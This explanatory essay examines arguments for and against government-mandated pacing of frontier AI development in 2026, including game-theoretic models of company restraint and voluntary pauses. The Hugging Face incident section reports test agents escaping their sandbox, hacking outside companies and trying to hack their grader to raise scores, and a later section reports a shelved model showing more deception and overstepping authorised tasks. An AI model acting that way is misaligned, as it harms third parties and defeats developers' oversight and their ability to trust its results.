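# Objections to government-mandated pacing of AI development, and the replies to them

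## What pacing means and what has been proposed

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI systems become more capable, without stopping development. It became an issue in US politics in the second half of 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help build the means to pace development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and in November he outlined a law. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

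The dispute is mostly about mandates, which are pacing rules that a government imposes and enforces by law. The alternative is voluntary restraint, where a company chooses to slow, delay or withhold a model, either alone or under a non-binding pledge.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the group changes as companies overtake one another. "Pacing the frontier" means slowing the rate at which the best of these models improve.

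Proponents worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary on Amodei's proposals, describes three stages leading to it. At first humans design the experiments, write the code and grade the results, with AI helping. Later AI does most of that work while humans supervise. In the end AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with no human involved. Parekh places the industry in the middle stage, which fits the companies' own figures. Two Anthropic authors reported in June, according to Fortune (2026), that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Code volume is a crude measure of research progress, though. According to The Straits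 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei accepts that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for both the process and its end point, so two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether it has arrived. Parekh reserves the phrase for the last stage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it is already "starting to happen" across the industry.

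"Pacing" is defined nearly as loosely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built in a given jurisdiction. Amodei uses it to mean that training continues, but companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. So a person could support pacing in Ball's sense and still expect AI to improve faster in 2027 than it did in 2026.

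### Tools, waiting periods, licences and pauses

Much of the argument goes wrong because critics, and some reporters, treat four different policies as one.

The mildest proposal is to build the tools for slowing AI development, which would not slow anyone until they were used. This means working out how to measure the pace of AI research, how to check that a rival company or country is keeping to an agreement, and who would decide whether to slow down.

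A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before developers may use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. It restricts only that use. In the version Anthropic has adopted for itself, safety and security staff can use the new model from the start, but researchers trying to make future models more capable must wait until the period ends.

Under a licensing or approval regime, a developer needs a regulator's consent before releasing a model, or in stricter versions before training it. The delay lasts until the model passes its tests, so it can be short or indefinite.

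A general pause stops every company at the frontier from training more capable models, however good its safety record. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call for one in 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety, the institute later gathered over 50,000 signatures for a more selective and longer-lasting measure. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely.

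Different pacing proposals are easily confused. When Anthropic published its June figures, Fortune reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a narrower request from the same post, in which Anthropic favoured having the tools to pace frontier development, or "the option to slow or temporarily pause" it.

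### The Hugging Face incident

Proponents rely a good deal on an event of July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, which were running as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack either company. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

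Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he extrapolates from how the agents behaved. They worked as a group, sacrificed themselves for its success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. He argues that a group with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic harm. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

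The incident is direct evidence that agents under test can go far beyond the limits their developers set in pursuit of a score. The forecast of damage is a weaker claim because it depends on how fast capabilities grow and how well defences keep up, and Amodei offers it as a worry.

### The letter of 28 July

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories start from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that capabilities will then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need "the option to buy time". But they say that each company and country is under intense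 competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to pace the whole frontier together.

In one sentence, the signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They do not ask for a slowdown now, and they do not name any tool, threshold or agency. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

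The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of that day's list, preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total was 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) noted 1,324 on 2 August. Anthropic employees made up a little under half of the early signatories. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The 546 signatories from Anthropic were nearly a tenth of its staff, the 350 from OpenAI about one employee in thirty, and the 199 from Google DeepMind about one in fifty.

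These shares are small, and the headcounts are rough. The letter's weight comes more from the seniority of its signatories than from their number. Amodei and several Anthropic co-founders signed. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, conspicuously missing.

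The signatories agree on the one sentence but disagree widely about what should follow it. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and a colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter therefore shows broad support for preparing, but gives little indication of how many signatories would support a mandate.

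### Amodei's plan of September

On 12 September, Amodei went beyond asking for the ability to slow down and called for a slowdown: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were the Hugging Face incident and a sharp acceleration of AI progress since roughly the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing role in building its successors. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

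The first step is for each frontier company to host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The other steps depend on this one because, without some such check, no company could know whether its rivals were slowing down. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

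In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China, to the extent that compliance can be verified, while the United States keeps its controls on exports to China.

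According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington, in Parekh's summary, called it a hoax.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation that would bind only companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

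1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they begin to train it or to use it internally, and not just when they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cyberattack, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release or an internal training run, under a defined administrative process.
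3. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period would apply before a significantly more capable model could help improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and stop the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is the newest of these. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it can contribute to its successor, a company can complete at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast its models become. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. A waiting period therefore constrains a company little while new generations arrive months apart, and more as the cycle gets shorter. Much would depend on how a law defined "significantly more capable",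 since a developer could otherwise advance in steps too small to trigger the wait.

In September, Amodei considered two methods for the fifth principle, the thresholds and a limit on the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the second part of the same commentary, observes that this principle and the power to block training together come close to requiring a licence to train. That seems right, so critics who call the November plan a licensing regime fairly describe two of its five parts, though most headlines were about the waiting period.

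Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also wants any federal law to be primarily a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes weakening AI companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages at length and agrees with them.

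Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay of their own within hours. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. The heads of the two companies agree about pacing but have not agreed on a government mandate. Parekh notes that Amodei wants Congress to act and an agency able to stop a training run, while OpenAI's leaders name no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement.

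### Where US law stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that paces AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

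Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, requiring approval before any release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing, whereas the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is still a discussion draft. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals.

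Only the SAFE AI Act deals with pacing directly. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim reads this as, in effect, a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the bill on its first day in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, after the six to twelve months in Amodei's September warning had run out in September 2027 at the latest.

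Even without a statute, the government already holds back some frontier models case by case, so opponents of mandates are not defending a free market in these models. Over the summer the Trump administration restricted and selectively released frontier models with few published rules, Nolan reported. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Hashim describes Schiff's licensing bill as in effect a formal version of this practice. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and AI chief executives have signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

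Some states have their own laws. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, is a transparency act, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries it out will matter well beyond California. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier laws wrote to the AI companies, calling coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their choice to write to the companies suggests that even lawmakers who had already legislated thought the developers should act next. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but any federal bill still needs the president's signature.

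### Who objects, and why

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The proposals' opponents have little in common besides their opposition.

Some people want to leave restraint to the companies. Their free-choice argument is that a company can slow itself down if it thinks AI is moving too fast, so no mandate is needed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made this argument. Proponents of a mandate reply with the letter's premise about competitive pressure. The two sides disagree about how much one company can do, and what it would sacrifice, while its rivals carry on.

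Others fear that the United States would lose its lead over China, meaning the time by which its best models are ahead of China's. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control, because Anthropic itself says a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to agree. Amodei shares the fear but draws a different conclusion. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

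A third objection is regulatory capture, where the firms being regulated shape the rules to serve themselves. Companies already at the frontier could afford evaluators, audits and licences more easily than a newcomer could. Amodei acknowledged in September that he had been accused of this before for advocating regulation.

Finally, some people want regulation but distrust the companies proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and thinks the present contest among a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote, and was preparing to sell its shares to the public on the promise of an enormous market. Karpf, whose title includes the answer "Not Dario Amodei", objects to who would do the pacing.

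## The argument that companies can slow down by themselves

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks told him and Altman on X to "go ahead". Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March. He wrote that he could not see what the companies were seeing in the lab, but that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported their decision to be responsible. He also told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as Duster reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

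The argument depends most on another line of the post, quoted in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks told the two chief executives that they are the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it".

House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument on CNN the same day. He opposed a moratorium and warned Congress against rushing into an emergency session on AI, mainly because of China, and he wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Johnson objected to haste, so he could consistently support a law later, whereas Sacks rejected an approval process altogether.

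### The argument in steps

A social media post leaves out steps. With the missing ones supplied, the free-choice argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A handful of companies make up the frontier, and their leaders decide what to train and what to release.
2. Those leaders know more about their unreleased models than any official does.
3. If the models are dangerous, the companies have selfish reasons to be careful, because a disaster would cost them dearly.
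4. No law forces a company to build a more capable model. Each is free to slow down, and several are free to do so together.
5. The leaders of most of these companies say they want to slow down.
6. So the companies can bring about the slowdown themselves, and a mandate would add cost without adding safety.

Much of this is hard to dispute. Companies know more about their unreleased models than the government does, which is why Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies. Sacks himself made the point about selfish reasons when he accused the companies of hiding behind altruism when they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism, but it strengthens his case, because a company is more likely to slow down for selfish reasons than for noble ones.

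The political situation also supports this argument. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks it is unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. Anyone who wants a slowdown soon may have to rely on companies, whatever they think of mandates.

The argument's weak point is its inference that no government mandate is needed because companies are free to slow down themselves. Drivers in a traffic jam are all free to leave their cars at home, and most would be better off if everyone did, yet they still drive. Sacks partly answers this objection, because he told the companies to agree to slow down together rather than each do so alone. His answer does not settle whether antitrust law would allow such an agreement, or whether it would hold with nobody to enforce it.

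### Permissionless innovation

People reach Sacks's conclusion by two different arguments. The practical argument rests on a prediction that companies that want a slowdown can get one without a law, and it fails if they cannot. The principled argument is that developers should be free to build unless someone shows that they are doing harm. A person who believes this can concede that no company will ever slow down and still oppose a mandate.

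Sacks and the administration he advises have used both. In August, Sacks wrote that any regulatory agency for AI would hobble the US technology sector (Fortune, 2026). He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. He was objecting to companies having to ask permission at all, and that objection would apply even if they could not coordinate. According to an executive order of December 2025, American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

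Internet engineers used the phrase "permissionless innovation" to mean that anyone could put a new service online without asking the network's operators. Adam Thierer, a policy scholar, turned it into a general doctrine in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try out new technologies and business models unless opponents make a compelling case that these will do serious harm, and that society can deal with lesser problems as they appear. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their product is safe. Thierer's favourite precedent is the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which began from the principle that the private sector should lead. Johnson's preference for company leadership comes from the same tradition.

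Thierer does accept that precaution may be wise where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The harms at issue in the dispute over frontier AI meet only some of these conditions. The Hugging Face attack was tangible and immediate, but far from catastrophic. Losing control of a much more capable system might be catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody has shown that it is highly probable. Sacks thinks the case for precaution is weak, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

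Each default has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. Waiting for proof of harm works well when society can repair the damage and learn from it, as it can with most products, but not when a disaster leaves no chance to correct it. But if a forecast of catastrophe is enough to shift the burden of proof, people with an alarming enough forecast can block almost anything. Evidence about how companies behave will not settle this disagreement, which is about who has to prove what, though it does bear on the practical version of the argument.

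### A game for two companies

Proponents of a mandate reply that a company that slows down alone falls behind without stopping AI development, because its rivals carry on. Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of the July letter, attributes the pressure against slowing down to market competition and the companies' need to pay off debts and justify their valuations. A company with large fixed debts cannot easily accept a few poor quarters. The potential revenue is also enormous. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion.

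However, pressure creates a prisoner's dilemma only if the payoffs compare in a certain way, and nobody knows the real payoffs. A small example with invented numbers shows what must be true for the reply to work.

Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If they choose alike, each makes a market profit of 10. If only one races, it makes 14 and the slower company makes 4. Racing also raises the risk of an accident that hurts both of them. Each company's expected loss from accidents is 1 if neither races, 4 if one does and 7 if both do. Subtracting the loss from the profit gives what one company can expect:

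| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **This company slows** | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| **This company races** | 14 − 4 = 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

If its rival slows, a company gets 10 by racing and 9 by slowing. If its rival races, the company gets 3 by racing and 0 by slowing. A company that cares only about its own result will therefore race either way. Its rival reasons the same way, so each gets 3 when both could have had 9 by slowing.

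An agreement does not solve the problem. Suppose the two chief executives take Sacks's advice and promise each other not to build. Even if each expects the other to keep the promise, racing still yields 10, against 9 for slowing down, so each is tempted to break it.

Under a mandate with a fine of more than 3 for racing, slowing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. Such a law would raise each company's payoff from 3 to 9, and neither would ever pay the fine. So a company can race while sincerely lobbying for a limit on racing. Sacks's remark about permission doesn't account for this, because the companies in this game would be asking the government to bind their rivals and accepting the same limit in return.

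The example also shows that the proponents' reply is overstated. When one company slows alone, each company's expected accident loss falls from 7 to 4. But the slower company gives up 6 in profit to reduce its own expected loss by 3, while its racing rival's net payoff rises from 3 to 10. It would be more accurate to say that a company that slows alone loses ground and reduces the risk too little to make slowing worthwhile for it.

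### When a promise is enough

Changing one number can overturn this result. Suppose a company that races alone expects to lose 6 from accidents instead of 4, perhaps because it would get all the blame. Racing alone then yields 14 − 6 = 8, which is less than the 9 each company gets when both slow down. If both are slowing, neither has a reason to start racing.

But if both are racing, neither has a reason to stop alone, because it would get 0 instead of 3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both companies slowing or both racing, and they end up in the better one only if each is confident enough that the other will slow down. If the other company slows with probability *p*, slowing brings 9*p* on average and racing brings 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above three quarters.

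In this game Sacks is right, because the companies can make an agreement that will hold without a law as long as each is at least 75% sure that the other will keep it. A detailed commitment from a company that would suffer badly if caught breaking it might create that much confidence, but a general promise to be careful probably would not.

If the danger is greater still, companies do not need assurance that their rivals will slow down too. With the other numbers unchanged, a company that expected to lose more than 10 from a two-sided race would slow down whatever its rival did. This is awkward for proponents of a mandate, because the more dangerous a company's leaders think racing is for the company itself, the less they should need the government to give them a reason to stop. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes a related point to people who hoped to forestall a dangerous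 machine by building a safer one first. They could also try to prevent anyone from building dangerous machines, which Grace considered a basic and obvious option.

One reply to the awkward point is that the leaders of these companies disagree about the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, according to Platformer, is surprised that so much talk among AI developers is "so filled with doom". Suppose one company puts a lone racer's loss at 6 and the other puts it at 4. The less worried company races whatever the other does. The more worried one expects this and would get 3 by racing and 0 by slowing, so it races too. A single sceptical company is therefore enough to undo an agreement that all the others would have kept. The industry did split over the September call, as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). This makes step 5 of the free-choice argument weaker than it looks,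 because "most of these companies" may not be enough.

### Playing more than once

Frontier companies release new models several times a year, so they face the choice between slowing and racing repeatedly. This strengthens the free-choice argument considerably. With the original numbers, racing is always the better choice in a single round. But if each company slows for as long as the other does and races for good after a breach, a company that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 6 in every later round. It then has nothing to gain by cheating as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in seven.

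One in seven is a low bar, so a voluntary slowdown could survive even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if two assumptions hold. First, the companies must notice cheating quickly. If the chance of another round is one half, the bargain survives when cheating takes two rounds to detect but fails when it takes three. Second, there must be later rounds in which to punish the cheat. Recursive self-improvement threatens this assumption. If a company that gets ahead once can use its model to build the next one and pull away for good, the contest is in effect a single round.

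Sacks rejected that picture in August 2025. He argued that the best models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept "leapfrogging each other", which he took as evidence against a single model racing away from the rest (Fortune, 2025). If he is still right, companies have time to monitor and punish one another, so voluntary restraint has a fair chance. If AI's growing role in building its successors instead gives one company a runaway lead, the case for a mandate is much stronger. Much of the dispute about mandates therefore depends on whether one company can get far enough ahead to escape retaliation.

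### What decides which game the companies are in

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), set out five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety, each of which matches a value in the example. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another (a high *p*), gain a lot from mutual restraint (the 9), lose little if they restrain themselves alone (the 0), gain little by exploiting a restrained rival (the 10), and suffer badly if everyone races (the 3). Companies and governments can change all five conditions, so the paper does not treat the prisoner's dilemma as a fixed feature of AI development.

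*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose ability minus *s* is highest wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it is unsafe, everyone gets nothing. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or how much they mind losing to each other.

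Suppose every team can see the others' abilities, and the leader is ahead by a margin *d* and takes a level of precaution *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own precaution to just below *s* − *d*, which is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will stay behind as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*, so that is the most precaution the leader can take without being overtaken. With a margin of 0.2 and the greatest possible enmity, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With half that enmity, it chooses 0.4 and the chance is 60%. Once the margin is as large as the enmity, the leader can be as careful as it likes.

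So a company that is far ahead can slow down on its own, at least until its rivals catch up, but companies that are level cannot. This makes Sacks's two positions hard to combine. In August 2025 he called the situation "Goldilocks" because five major American companies were competing vigorously, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). This reassured him because no single company could dominate. In the race model, close competition is the most dangerous arrangement and gives a leader the least room for restraint.

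**The number of rivals.** More teams usually means a smaller gap between the best two. If abilities are spread evenly at random over some range, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger. Agreements are also harder to keep among many teams. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2022), Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni simulated how cooperation spreads among AI developers. They concluded that coordination has the best chance in small groups where cooperating requires little sacrifice and the perceived risk of failure is high. The free-choice argument is fairly strong on this point because there are few frontier companies compared with most industries, although Chinese developers add to the number.

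Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is just behind can tell how much safety it must give up to win. Teams that know nothing about anyone's ability have less reason to cut precautions that far. This seems to contradict the assurance game, where companies slow down only if they are confident that the others will too.

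The race model concerns information about how capable a rival is, while the assurance game concerns information about whether the rival is keeping its word. A company could let outsiders confirm that it had observed a waiting period without revealing how good its new model was. Company reports are a poor substitute for such a check. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that Anthropic's own staff are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators would do better if they told rivals about a company's conduct but not its capabilities. A company can host them without a statute, so this voluntary step could make further voluntary action easier.

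**Who bears the harm.** The example was a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depending on whether the lone racer expected to lose 4 or 6, and those numbers cover only the company's own loss. The company counts damage to everyone else only if a court, a customer or its own conscience makes it do so. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (2026), Josh Marshall writes that the history of Big Tech over the past quarter century is largely one of badly accounted-for externalities, meaning costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. Marshall dislikes Sacks but agrees with him that liability matters. If the law made AI companies pay for most of the harm they cause, step 3 of the free-choice argument would be much stronger. Even then, a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt a company would cost it no more than it owned, so companies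 have the least financial reason to count in full the harms that worry proponents most.

A later model gives less support to a general mandate. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues simulated developers who copy whichever strategy is succeeding. In short races, developers who ignore safety win and society is worse off, much as in the earlier work. But private and public interests conflict only at certain combinations of risk and speed, and outside them regulation may achieve nothing. In long races, society would even gain from more risk-taking under some conditions. The model describes an idealised race, so it cannot show which of these conditions real companies face. But it weakens the assumption, common among proponents, that competition alone proves the need for a law.

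On balance, conditions in late 2026 look closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Sacks allows. The leading companies are close together, they disagree about the danger, and much of the possible harm would fall on other people. The small number of companies and their willingness to host evaluators are evidence against a prisoner's dilemma. None of this evidence includes measured payoffs, so it does not support a confident claim that the industry is in one game or the other.

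### The race to the top

Amodei, who also wants a mandate, gives the fullest account of how one company's restraint can spread. He calls it the "Race to the Top". In the November essay, he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to draw other companies into them. He explicitly distinguishes it from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff, which puts pressure on rivals to match them.

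Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of one of its responsible practices. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has seen something similar with customers and the media.

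In the example, suppose a company that slows alone wins staff and customers worth *b* from its racing rival. The racer then gets 10 − *b* and the slower company gets *b*. Once *b* is above 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Once it is above 3, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so nobody needs a mandate. A *b* of 3 is nearly a third of a company's ordinary profit of 10, so slowing would have to attract staff and customers strongly.

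There is little evidence that this mechanism is so strong. Amodei has seen the hiring first-hand, but he has an interest in believing the story, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. Rivals may also take an interest in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism is most believable for practices that barely slow a company down, such as publishing a risk report. It is less believable for slowing down itself, because the companies compete on speed.

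Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also accelerates the whole field. A company can therefore defend going faster as a way to influence how fast everyone goes. In November 2026, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's call. Amodei counters that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

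He does not claim that setting an example is enough. In January, as Quartz paraphrased him, he argued that the prize was too great for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it down. Anthropic now follows parts of his proposals voluntarily, and he is asking Congress to bind the companies that do not follow its example.

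## What companies have done without a mandate

Sacks argues that companies can slow down by themselves, and two have done so. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its training and shelved a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. No statute required any of these steps. How strongly they support his argument depends on what the companies gave up, for how long, and whether anyone outside could confirm it.

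| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
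| Anthropic | The model Mythos | Four months | Safety |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Safeguards lagging behind capabilities |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | A first step towards a speed limit |

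### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened security and began its first pause, as Kahn noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). The pause covered only some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Pausing this training was sensible because the agents had attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a score.

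A month later OpenAI had to pause again, this time more broadly and for eleven days. The resulting changes may matter more than the lost time. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which would mean that the September incident is still causing delays long after training resumed.

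GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI shelved it over its own test results, before any customer had used it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. However, customers had to wait only until November for a successor, and cancelling a release need not slow research, because staff can keep building the next model.

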